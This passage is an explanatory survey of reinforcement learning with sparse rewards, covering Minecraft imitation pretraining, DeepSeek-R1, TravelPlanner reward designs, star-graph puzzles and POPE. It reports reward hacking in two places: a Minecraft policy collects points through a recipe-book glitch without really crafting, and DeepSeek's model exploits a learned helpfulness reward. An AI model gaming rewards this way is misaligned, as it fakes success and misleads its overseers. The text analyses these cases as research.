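2. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that works out the player's action at each moment of a video. It predicted key presses with 90.6% accuracy.
3. They ran this model on about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy to imitate the resulting actions. They called this policy the *foundation model*.

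An inverse dynamics model can infer an action much more easily than a policy can predict one, because it sees later frames as well as earlier ones. If the inventory is open in the next frame, the player probably just pressed the key that opens it. A policy has to predict that key press from earlier frames alone, which requires some idea of what the player is trying to do. In later tests, about 100 hours of recordings, costing around $2,000, were nearly as useful as the full set.

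Without any reward, the foundation model learned to chop trees, make planks and build crafting tables. It also swam, hunted animals, and climbed by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underneath itself. But it rarely did the useful things, averaging 0.19 crafting tables per hour against 5.44 for the paid players, and it got no further toward a diamond pickaxe.

A second round of imitation used about 3,000 hours of video from the opening minutes of new games. The resulting *early-game model* made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and collected 4.3 times as many logs, but showed no new skills. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) later tested an early-game model from this project. It obtained sticks in 53% of hour-long games. It also obtained some stone and iron, but by accident, for example from explosions or chests.

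### Four training runs

Baker and colleagues used a variant of PPO to train a smaller version of the policy, with 248 million parameters. A run took about six days on 80 GPUs and more than 56,000 CPUs. It covered 1.4 million games, or about 27 years of play. Three of the four runs started from a policy trained on video, and two of those three added a KL penalty for moving away from that policy.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Average reward | Furthest progress |
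|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost 0 | Occasional sticks, from breaking leaves |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | Yes | About 25 | Diamond pickaxe |
| Early-game model | No | Stalled early | Crafting table |

The randomly initialized policy never learned to collect logs reliably, even though the first log brought a reward. Collecting that log was already a cold start, because random actions rarely achieve it, whereas they get the first step of the corridor right half the time.

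The run that started from the foundation model got much further but couldn't smelt iron. Baker and colleagues think the model was too unlikely to smelt an ingot, even when it had everything it needed. Training the model further to imitate videos of the game's opening minutes got the policy past this point, although those videos would rarely show anyone smelting iron.

A policy that starts out better can end up learning less. In a preliminary experiment, the team also tried a model that had imitated people building simple houses. It made 213 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model, and it also made wooden and stone tools. It learned faster than the early-game model at first, but after about 800,000 games it had fallen slightly behind and was less likely to smelt iron. The house builders had used stone tools at most, so their recordings probably contained little work with iron.

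The best run compares well with people who had the same goal and the same ten minutes:

| Item | Trained policy | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The policy did better than people until the last step, crafting the pickaxe. Most people who found a diamond went on to make the pickaxe, while the policy did so only about one time in eight. Each training result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences between runs could be due to chance.

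### Skills that earn nothing yet

Without the KL penalty, training stalled after about 100,000 games. The policy learned to obtain logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items that the early-game model could get before reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues think it lost the later skills while practising these four.

The videos include people using furnaces, so the policy may start with some tendency to smelt iron at a furnace when it has ore. Early in training it never gets that far, so smelting earns no reward. But the same network parameters control all of the policy's behaviour, so updates that improve chopping can also change what it would do at a furnace. Suppose it would originally have smelted iron on 1 in 100 visits to a furnace, and training to collect logs reduces this to 1 in 10,000. It would then need about 10,000 visits instead of 100 to earn its first reward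 for an ingot, which amounts to a new cold start.

The penalty is

$$\rho \, D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

where π_pre is a frozen copy of the starting policy and π_θ is the policy in training. This works like kickstarting's loss, with the policy's own earlier self as the teacher. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each round of updates, to about 0.03 by the end. A weight that stayed high would have kept the policy from pursuing the reward, and a low one from the start failed to protect its skills.

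The penalty also replaces the usual entropy bonus. OpenAI argued in its summary of the project that imitating people is likely to be much more useful for exploration than acting randomly. A person who has just made a pickaxe tends to mine something with it, while random key presses mostly cancel each other out.

The comparison is somewhat weaker evidence of forgetting than it appears, because the penalty also limits how much the policy can change in one update. At the normal learning rate, the run without the penalty didn't even learn to collect logs. Baker and colleagues tried five learning rates for that run and reported the best, but some of the remaining difference could come from unstable training.

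Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, tested the explanation more directly. Their NetHack policy, trained to imitate a hand-written program, scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level of the dungeon. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse, and it never recovered. When they started games on later levels, they found that the policy had lost skills it had before reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty like the one used in Minecraft, its score rose to more than 10,000.

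The same penalty failed completely on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the policy had learned to play only from the seventh room onwards and then had to play from the beginning. The penalty applies to the situations that the policy encounters in training, so it made the policy copy its old behaviour in the early rooms, where that behaviour was useless. The penalty worked when it was applied only to stored situations from the later rooms, because the policy could then learn the early rooms without forgetting the rest.

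Minecraft is closer to the NetHack case because the videos cover the beginning of the game as well as the later stages, so the frozen policy gives reasonable guidance from the first log of wood onwards. Because it is frozen, it also keeps its tendency to smelt iron. When the new policy reaches a furnace, the penalty can pull the new policy back towards what people do there.

### Crafting without a crafting table

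Dharna and colleagues describe a failure that is missing from the 2022 paper. In Minecraft's recipe book, a player can click on an item to lay out its ingredients for crafting. If the player then closes the inventory too soon, the item can appear in the inventory without having been crafted. The game doesn't record it as crafted and the player can't use it, but the reward function counted it as obtained.

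A policy trained from the foundation model learned to collect points this way. It got its point for a crafting table without spending any planks, but had no table on which to make a wooden pickaxe. Policies trained from the early-game model did not learn to do this. The researchers think this is because the early-game model had a stronger tendency to craft properly, having been trained on videos that consistently showed people making tables and simple tools.

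The reward table helps to show why this matters. A fake table and a real one both earn 1 point, but the real one can lead to a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a furnace, worth 4 more. If the policy goes on to get all of these with probability q and otherwise gets none, a real table is worth

$$1 + 4q$$

points, ignoring discounting. At q = 2%, this is 1.08, so the trick pays better if it works just 10% more often than real crafting. At q = 50%, a real table is worth 3 points, and the trick would have to work more than three times as often. A policy that can already use a table therefore has a reason to make a real one, while a weaker policy has almost none. Dharna and colleagues likewise suggest that a policy abandons the trick once it reaches the later items often enough.

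Imitation alone doesn't prevent this, because behaviour cloning includes no check on whether the table works afterwards. A KL penalty would probably not discourage it much either, since clicking on the right recipe and closing the menu a moment too early is a small departure from what people do. The policy had learned what crafting looks like on the screen, and the reward depended only on whether the item appeared. Rewarding the crafting events that the game records would have closed this loophole.

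It is less clear how much damage the trick did. The researchers suspected it was the main reason training from the foundation model failed even at the items needed for a pickaxe. But the run published in 2022 got as far as furnaces and iron ore, so it must usually have made working tools. The two accounts may describe different runs, and the published one attributes the failure instead to the low chance of smelting iron.

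### Diamonds without demonstrations

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, a program that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from sparse rewards with no human data. DreamerV3 learns to predict what will happen in the game and practises on its own predictions, so it learns more from each real attempt. Baker and colleagues were therefore too broad in describing tasks like theirs as impossible to learn from scratch with reinforcement learning, though DreamerV3's goal was a diamond, not a diamond pickaxe.

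Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without practising in the real game. Using a mouse and keyboard, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7%. Hafner and colleagues also used a KL penalty to keep its policy close to the one learned by imitating people.

By October 2026, general-purpose language models could finish the whole game with a different method. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents that were not built for Minecraft the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents controlled their characters by writing short programs instead of using a mouse and keyboard. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

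## DeepSeek-R1 and TravelPlanner: a supervised warm start, then sparse or dense reward

The Minecraft reward was almost useless until the policy had learned from videos of people playing. A language model starts in a better position because its first stage of training is already a kind of imitation, in which it learns to predict text that people wrote, including many worked solutions to mathematics problems. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much such a model can improve from a sparse reward alone.

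### Learning mathematics from right and wrong answers

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They trained the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3 Base. They skipped the usual *warm start*, a round of supervised training on good examples before reinforcement learning.

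The model had to write its reasoning between special tags and then give an answer. A script rewarded correct answers and proper use of the tags with equal weight, but did not score the reasoning. For mathematics, the script compared the answer with the answer key, and for programming it ran tests.

Each update used 32 questions with 16 answers to each. Over 10,400 updates, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although the reward did not score length or self-correction.

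This success is consistent with the cold-start argument because the base model could already solve some of the problems. If it had solved every AIME problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers would have contained at least one correct answer 93% of the time. The true share would be lower because some problems are much harder than others, but the training questions included easier ones from regional contests. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, another set of competition problems, the model was right about 55% of the time near the start of training.

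The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), attributes this head start to the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining text. Some web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from stronger ones. To rule out exposure to the output of reasoning models, the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, released a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the model's instruction-tuned version.

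Early in the project, the team tried reinforcement learning on base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve, so the team recommends starting with a large one. But Qwen2-Math-7B also improved, and it was no larger than the models that failed, so size can't be the only factor. Its specialised training in mathematics probably helped.

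### What the "cold-start data" were for

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. On IF-Eval, a test of following precise instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, compared with 58.6% for the base model.

For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore began with supervised training on a few thousand examples, called "cold-start data". *DeepSeek-R1* describes the motivation as "primarily product-driven", although the name suggests a remedy for missing rewards. The paper also mentions avoiding an unstable early phase of training, though R1-Zero had shown that the model could learn without supervised training first.

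The examples came mostly from R1-Zero. The team sampled several solutions to each problem and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others the same way, and people checked the results. The table shows scores at four points, in percent.

| Model | 2024 AIME | 2024 Chinese olympiad | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
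| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| R1 after the warm start | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

Supervised training on a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0% before it received any reward, but those examples contained what R1-Zero had learned from 10,400 updates. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, slightly below R1-Zero's. The finished R1, which went through another supervised stage and more reinforcement learning, did a little better than R1-Zero on the AIME and clearly worse on the Chinese olympiad.

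The warm start thus made the model much better at following instructions, but there is little evidence that it improved the model's mathematics. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two models also differed in training length and rewards. R1's reinforcement learning took 41,000 GPU-hours and R1-Zero's took 101,000, but R1 needed R1-Zero's solutions to begin with, so the warm start didn't reduce the total compute.

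R1's training also included a small shaping reward, equal to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward stopped the model from mixing languages and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. The team accepted the lower coding scores because readers prefer text in one language.

### Why DeepSeek did not score the steps

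The team had tried a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution, but gave it up for three reasons. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Checking whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, they expected the policy to learn to exploit any learned reward model, which would force them to keep retraining that model. They still found process reward models useful for choosing the best of several finished answers.

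DeepSeek's researchers saw the model exploit a learned reward for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. In the last stage of training R1, they therefore used rewards for human preferences only in the final 400 of 1,700 updates.

A critic has a similar difficulty with long answers. The model may write something and later reject it, so the first half of an answer is a poor predictor of the final reward. The team compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common setting of λ = 0.95, where the critic's later predictions affect the advantage. At λ = 1, where those predictions cancel out, PPO did almost as well as GRPO.

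These results are evidence against learned judges more than against dense rewards in general. *DeepSeek-R1* cautions that its failed attempts don't prove that step scores can't work. Cheng and colleagues later got stable training from step scores by also checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems.

### How small a warm start can be

When the base model hardly ever succeeds, a warm start must instead produce enough variation in reward for reinforcement learning to begin. That may take far less data than teaching the model the whole task.

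Razin and colleagues tested this on NarrativeQA, where the model often continued the passage instead of answering the question. A full supervised stage before reinforcement learning had greatly raised the reward, so they tried shortening it. With 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the training steps in the supervised stage, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full stage.

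The supervised examples improved the reward directly and also made reinforcement learning more effective. Reinforcement learning raised the reward roughly 5 to 18 times as much after a warm start as without one. The number of prompts on which all likely answers scored about the same also fell considerably, which fits the explanation that such prompts had been holding learning back.

These experiments used small models, and the missing behaviour was simple. A model that continues a passage instead of answering the question may need only a few examples to learn to answer, but one that lacks the mathematics for a problem probably needs many more.

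Supervised training on enough examples from a strong teacher can do better than reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME after DeepSeek trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of R1. The same base model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning. But the supervised model could learn so much only because R1 already existed, and a student that only copies a teacher's text gets no practice correcting its own mistakes.

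### Planning a trip under four rewards

R1-Zero had no cold start, so its results can't show whether a dense reward would help with one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse and dense rewards on a task that the base models almost never completed.

The task comes from TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a language model plans trips. An easy query might ask for three days in Myrtle Beach for one person with a budget of $1,400, and a hard one for a week in three Texan cities for two people, with no flights, no shared rooms and permission to smoke. The model looks up information such as flights, restaurants and hotels in a local database, one tool call at a time, and then writes an itinerary.

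A program runs two kinds of check on the itinerary. Eight *commonsense* checks cover mistakes such as inventing a hotel, repeating a restaurant or leaving out a night's accommodation. The *hard constraint* checks cover the user's own requirements, such as the budget or room type. A plan succeeds only if it passes every check. Even a model that passed each commonsense check 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all eight only 66% of the time. Kimi-K2.5, a much larger model, succeeded on 11.8% of the queries.

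Wu and colleagues compared four rewards:

- **SUM** adds up all the scores, including the share of checks passed in each category and a bonus for passing a whole category.
- **MACRO** drops the partial shares. It gives a point for passing every commonsense check, a point for meeting every hard constraint, and another for doing both.
- **SUCCESS** gives 1 for a fully correct plan and 0 for anything else.
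- **CURRICULUM** uses SUM for the first two passes through the training queries, MACRO for the next two and SUCCESS for the last.

Suppose a plan passes seven of the eight commonsense checks and meets two of three hard constraints. SUM gives it 7/8 + 2/3, or about 1.54, while MACRO and SUCCESS give it 0. If the model fixes the remaining commonsense mistake, SUM rises to about 2.67 and MACRO to 1, but SUCCESS stays at 0.

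### The warm start does the first part

Before any reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues had a large teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, attempt 5,000 queries that they had generated for training. They kept only the attempts that succeeded and followed the required format, leaving 1,198 examples with an average of about nine tool calls. They then trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on these examples, keeping this stage short so that the models would still explore.

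Each model was then trained with GRPO on 1,000 new queries, with eight plans per query and about 155 updates in total. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test queries for which the finished plan passed every check.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Warm start only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Warm start, then SUM | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Warm start, then MACRO | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
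| Warm start, then SUCCESS | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Warm start, then CURRICULUM | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

The base models had a severe cold start. At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight plans contain no success, so the SUCCESS reward would have given almost no gradient. After the warm start, if all queries were equally hard, the share of groups with no success would be 56% for the smallest model, 35% for the middle one and 17% for the largest. Those groups are still wasted, but plenty remain for the model to learn from.

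All four rewards then raised the success rate to between 2.9 and 5.1 times its level after the warm start. At each size, the four results were within six points of one another.

Every run began from a warm-started model that was already past the worst of the cold start, so the experiment doesn't test whether a dense reward could have replaced the warm start. The untrained 7B model already passed 56% of the individual commonsense checks, so SUM could have given some of its failed plans higher rewards than others from the first update.

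### Is the sparse reward worse?

Wu and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards alone are suboptimal, because SUCCESS did not come first at any model size. The evidence is weak. SUCCESS trailed the best reward by 1.1 points at 1.5B, 3.3 at 3B and 1.9 at 7B. With 1,000 test queries, the difference between two such success rates has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could easily produce gaps of up to about 4 points. All the models answered the same queries, which may make the comparison somewhat more precise.

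Training runs also vary by chance, and the study reports one result per setting, without error bars. If all four rewards were equally good, any given one would still have a 42% chance of not coming first at any of the three sizes. Averaged over the sizes, SUM scored 47.6%, CURRICULUM 47.3%, SUCCESS 47.1% and MACRO 45.7%.

They also conclude that the best reward depends on model size. CURRICULUM came first at the two smaller sizes and last at 7B, where it was 5.8 points behind SUM. That gap is larger than the choice of test queries would normally produce, but it is the largest of 18 possible comparisons between single runs.

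The case for denser rewards is stronger on learning speed. The training curves in the appendix show the two smaller models learning faster with CURRICULUM, while dense rewards worked well for the 7B model from the start. Under SUCCESS, the 1.5B model made little clear progress early on, whereas the 7B model improved quickly, as one would expect from their shares of groups without a success. Li and colleagues similarly found that partial credit for programs sped up early training but brought no lasting advantage.

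For the smallest model, the algorithm seems to have mattered more than the reward. With the MACRO reward, GRPO reached 30.1%. DAPO, a variant that discards groups in which every plan scores the same, reached 36.9%, and ARPO, which starts extra branches where the model is uncertain, reached 37.5%. Neither beat GRPO at the larger sizes.

### Losses on other tasks

Wu and colleagues also tested the models on seven sets of factual questions, with a Wikipedia search engine as the only tool. The 7B model averaged 41.9% after the warm start. Training with SUM, the reward that produced the best travel plans, lowered this the most, to 36.7%, with a drop on all seven sets. Training with MACRO raised it slightly, to 42.9%.

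They suggest that an overly dense reward makes the model fit the travel task too closely. But SUCCESS, the sparsest reward, also lowered the average, to 38.7%, so density can't be the whole explanation. And SUM raised the average in the smaller models, from 11.5% to 24.3% at 1.5B and from 30.7% to 31.6% at 3B.

### Training only on hard queries

The difficulty of the training queries affected the success rate much more than the choice of reward did. Wu and colleagues trained the 3B model with CURRICULUM on four sets of 1,000 queries. The mixed set, with easy, medium and hard queries in a 4:3:3 ratio, gave a success rate of 49.9%. Easy queries alone gave 45.3%, medium ones 41.1% and hard ones 25.9%.

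The model trained on hard queries still improved on the 12.2% from its warm start, but training was unstable. It passed all the commonsense checks on only 48.4% of the test queries, compared with 83.0% for the model trained on the mixture. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of successful plans. Easy queries let a model practise the basic rules and succeed often enough to learn.

However, the rarity of successful plans can't fully explain the result, because CURRICULUM begins with the SUM reward. For the first two of the five passes, the model earned partial reward even when every plan failed, but it still learned far less than it did from a mixture that included easier trips.

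## Graph search and hard mathematics: when every sampled answer is wrong

The travel-planning models had a warm start before reinforcement learning, but they still learned far more when the training set included easy trips. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh tested whether easier examples can replace the warm start. They trained a small language model on a puzzle that it never solved, first with methods designed for scarce rewards and then with easier puzzles mixed in.

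### A star with ten branches

The puzzle is a star-shaped graph, with several branches that meet only at a central node. The model receives a list of connected pairs of nodes, the central node, and the node at the tip of one branch. It has to write out the path from the center to that tip. It earns 1 point if the whole path is correct and 0 otherwise.

In one example, the pairs are 81–252, 97–124, 285–182, 97–285, 97–81 and 124–199. The centre is 97 and the destination is 252, so the answer is 97, 81, 252. This graph has three branches, and each path has three nodes including the centre. The untrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved about 20% of graphs of this size. Picking one of the three branches at random and then finding the next node 60% of the time would give the same score.

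The hard version has ten branches and ten nodes per path. The model has to choose the right branch out of ten and then find eight more nodes. If it still found each node 60% of the time, it would succeed with probability

$$\frac{1}{10} \times 0.6^8 \approx 0.0017$$

or about once in 600 attempts. In training it never succeeded at all, probably because a node is harder to find in a list of 90 pairs than in a list of six. The model could avoid the search by starting at the destination, since only one route leads from there to the centre. But the solutions that Prakash and Buvanesh describe search outwards, one branch at a time.

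### Step scores that are all zero

With no successes, ordinary GRPO has no gradient. One alternative, *VinePPO*, scores each step of an answer separately. It stops after every step, has the model finish the answer several times (three in this experiment), and takes the average reward as the value V of that point. The advantage of step i is the change in value:

$$A_i = V(\text{after step } i) - V(\text{before step } i)$$

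If one in three continuations sampled from the point before a step succeeds, and two in three succeed from the point after it, VinePPO gives the step an advantage of 1/3. But if every continuation fails, V and every advantage are zero, so VinePPO can't help the policy find its first success.

*Progress rewards* use a second policy, called the prover, to finish the answers. A step earns credit if it makes the prover more likely to succeed. Each step's weight in the update is

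$$A(y) + 5\,A_i^{\mu}$$

where A(y) is the ordinary advantage of the whole answer and A_i^μ is the change in the prover's success rate. The standard prover is a copy of the starting model that gets four tries at each continuation and needs only one of them to be correct. On the hard graphs all four tries failed, so this term was zero too.

*Best-of-N training* changes the goal. The model gets credit if at least one of N answers is right, which should encourage it to try different approaches. If p is the probability of failure, the weights on correct and wrong answers are

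$$g^+ = \frac{N p^{N-1}}{1 - p^N}, \qquad g^- = \frac{N(1 - p^{N-1})}{1 - p^N}$$

Wrong answers count against the model here, so a group of failures does change the policy. Prakash and Buvanesh tested this on graphs with five branches of five nodes, which GRPO could solve. The model started repeating the same characters. A stronger KL penalty prevented the repetition, but the success rate stayed at zero.

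The paper attributes this to weights on wrong answers that become very large when failure is almost certain. But by its own formula, when N = 8, g⁻ stays between 7 and 8 at every failure rate, and only g⁺ grows without limit. A likelier cause is that there were no correct answers to balance the wrong ones, so every update pushed the model away from what it had just written without making any better answer more likely.

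All these methods solved the three-branch graphs, where the model started at 20%. VinePPO needed fewer updates than GRPO there, although each update took about five times as long.

Progress rewards should work better with a prover that can solve the puzzle, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained two. They trained one only on graphs with five branches of five nodes, and it solved about 65% of the hard graphs. They trained the other on a mixture of both sizes, and it solved about 85%. With these provers, 50% to 60% of the steps received a nonzero score. The learner still never solved a hard graph, and many of its answers degenerated into repeated characters or words.

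Prakash and Buvanesh think the provers were too different from the learner. The provers may also have been too strong. A prover that is right 65% of the time would succeed at least once in four independent tries 98.5% of the time. It could then often recover from a bad step as easily as from a good one, so the scores would depend little on the quality of the step.

### Which easier graphs helped

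With the first prover, practice on smaller graphs had already helped with larger ones. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore trained the original model on equal numbers of hard graphs and graphs with five branches of five nodes each. They used ordinary GRPO, but did not divide by the standard deviation, and rewarded only correct paths. The model learned to solve the hard graphs.

Two other mixtures failed:

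- With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, even on graphs with ten.
- With five branches of two nodes, the destination is directly connected to the centre. The model learned to look up that pair in the list and never learned to back out of a wrong branch.

In both cases the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. The first failure is a little surprising, because a model that checks two of ten branches should find the destination a fifth of the time if it can follow them to the end. The model had probably not learned to follow long branches reliably either.

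Training on a mixture of all three easy sizes and the hard one worked, and the training reward reached 1.0. In this puzzle, at least, nobody had to know in advance which easy graphs would help.

Prakash and Buvanesh attribute the result to skills the model learns on medium-sized graphs, where it is rewarded for following a branch to its end without inventing nodes, then going back and trying the next branch. Once it can do this, it no longer has to find a long sequence of correct tokens by luck. They tested only one small model on one artificial task and leave open whether the same holds for mathematics or programming.

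Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved a related result for a simpler puzzle. The graph has two separate chains, and the model must name the last node of the chain that contains a given starting node. It moves from node to node until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward if it has reached the correct end. An example is easy when the starting node is near the end of its chain.

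For a one-layer transformer, policy gradients provably learn to follow the chain step by step if enough of the training examples start near the end. The number of updates needed grows only polynomially. The trained model can also handle starts further from the end than any in training. If the share of these easy examples shrinks to zero as the chains grow, the policy barely changes even after exponentially long training.

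A model that moves at random in this puzzle ends up on the right chain half the time, so rewards are common. But when the start is far from the end, getting slightly better at following the chain hardly changes the success rate, so the gradient nearly vanishes. When the start is only one step from the end, a slight improvement immediately raises the reward. Every easy example is also the last part of some hard one, so whatever the model learns from the easy example applies directly to the hard one.

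### Mathematics problems that fail 128 times

Mathematics problems are rarely related so simply. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, make 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, a widely used training set. It failed every attempt on more than half of the problems. Their experiments used 256 problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row, drawn from this set and two others.

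The model could solve some of these problems. Qu and colleagues measured its average success rate on them at 0.57%. A problem with that success rate has a 48% chance of going unsolved through 128 attempts. Training could therefore begin from occasional successes, which the star-graph model never had.

The first attempt to produce more successes used an entropy bonus, combined with a KL penalty, to make the model explore. This left about as many problems unsolved as ordinary training did, and the model's word choices became more and more random until the model could not recover.

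Next they loosened PPO's clipping so that one update could raise the probability of a rare correct solution further. This also made the model's outputs more random, and it solved no more problems. Their explanation is that a single update takes probability away from the words the model would normally choose but can't move enough of it onto the rare solution, so the distribution becomes flatter and the next attempts are more random.

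The third attempt was to optimise *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A wrong answer shares the credit when other answers in its group are correct. With eight answers, one of them correct, and k = 4, the correct answer gets a weight of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.21. Sharing credit keeps answers varied on problems the model can already solve, but on hard problems it weakens the contrast between a rare success and the failures in its group. If all eight answers fail, every weight is zero. Higher values of k made the results steadily worse, even when measured by pass@k.

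### Starting from part of a solution

POPE (privileged on-policy exploration) gives the model the beginning of a known solution, usually written by a person, and an instruction to study it and continue from there. The continuation earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct. The policy gradient applies only to the continuation, so the model never learns to imitate the supplied solution.

Qu and colleagues chose the prefix length by trying several evenly spaced cut-off points and keeping the shortest prefix from which the starting model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts included a prefix, and the other half were the same problems without one. The table gives success rates in percent, all measured without a prefix. The benchmark scores are for one attempt.

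| Training problems | Hard set, 1 attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| 256 hard, with prefixes | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| 256 hard and 256 easy, with prefixes | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
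| 256 hard and 1,000 easy, with prefixes | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Without easy problems, the prefixes raised the one-attempt score on the hard set by only 2 points but the 16-attempt score by nearly 10, so they mainly increased the number of problems the model could sometimes solve. The model had trained on those problems, though, and the gains on new problems were less consistent. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, the prefixes made no real difference on the AIME and added 3.4 points on HMMT, a harder competition. Each test has 30 problems, so 3.4 points is about one problem. The easy problems raised the AIME score far more than the prefixes did.

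The prefix serves the same purpose as the guide in jump-starting, but it never gets shorter, so it is less obvious why the model should learn to solve problems without it. Qu and colleagues point out that reasoning models often recheck earlier steps and start again. A model given a person's first steps may return to the start of the problem and work forward in its own way. When such an attempt succeeds, the model learns how to continue from points it could also have reached unaided.

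To test this, they changed the instruction so that the model had to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning anything from the partial solution. The model then solved more problems with the prefix and fewer without it, as the explanation predicts.

The more obvious approach, supervised training on the human solutions, left the one-attempt score on the hard set at 2.0% and lowered the AIME score from 48.1% to 33.9%. Supervised training on the prefixes together with the model's own correct continuations scored higher on the hard set, at 5.1%, but still did worse than plain reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning afterwards added little, because the supervised stage had made the model's answers too uniform.

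The contrast with DeepSeek-R1's warm start probably comes from the examples. DeepSeek-R1's examples were mostly long chains of reasoning generated by a model, while people tend to write short solutions that leave out the false starts.

### Why easy problems helped in one case and hurt in the other

Easy graphs helped the star-graph model learn, but easy problems roughly halved the gain on the hard mathematics set, and 1,000 of them nearly eliminated it. Qu and colleagues attribute the loss to *ray interference*, the tendency of a policy to keep improving on tasks where it already earns reward, at the expense of tasks where it doesn't.

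To see how this can happen, suppose one parameter controls the success rate p on a problem through the logistic curve, as in the corridor. The gradient for that parameter is p(1 − p). This is 0.21 for an easy problem that the model solves 30% of the time, and about 0.0057, or 37 times smaller, for a hard problem that it solves 0.57% of the time.

In a real network, the two problems share parameters, so some of the easy problem's update also affects the hard one. If 3% of it carries over, that is enough to cancel the hard problem's own progress when it pushes in the wrong direction, or to make that progress about twice as fast when it pushes in the right one. The easy problem's gradient shrinks once the model solves that problem reliably, but by then the hard problem's success rate may have fallen so far that a new cold start begins.

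In the star-graph task, the hard graphs produced no successes and therefore no gradient. Adding easy graphs could not slow learning on the hard ones, so any useful transfer was an improvement. The hard mathematics problems did produce a few successes, and training on them alone worked to some extent, so adding easy problems could disrupt that learning.

The easy examples also differed in how they related to the hard ones. A graph with five branches of five nodes requires the same procedure as one with ten branches of ten. Qu and colleagues instead chose their easy problems by success rate, about 30% in the main mixture, and training on a geometry problem may not help a model prove an inequality. The star-graph experiment shows that being easy isn't enough, since two of the three kinds of easy graph were useless on their own.

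Qu and colleagues examined this relation by training a model on one hard problem and one easy problem. They compared two easy problems of about the same difficulty, the ones whose text was most and least similar to the hard problem's. With the least similar one, the model learned the hard problem much more slowly than when it trained on the hard problem alone. The effect of the most similar one is unclear, because Qu and colleagues describe it in one place as slightly speeding up learning and in another as slowing it down considerably. Similar wording is also a crude sign that two problems need the same method.

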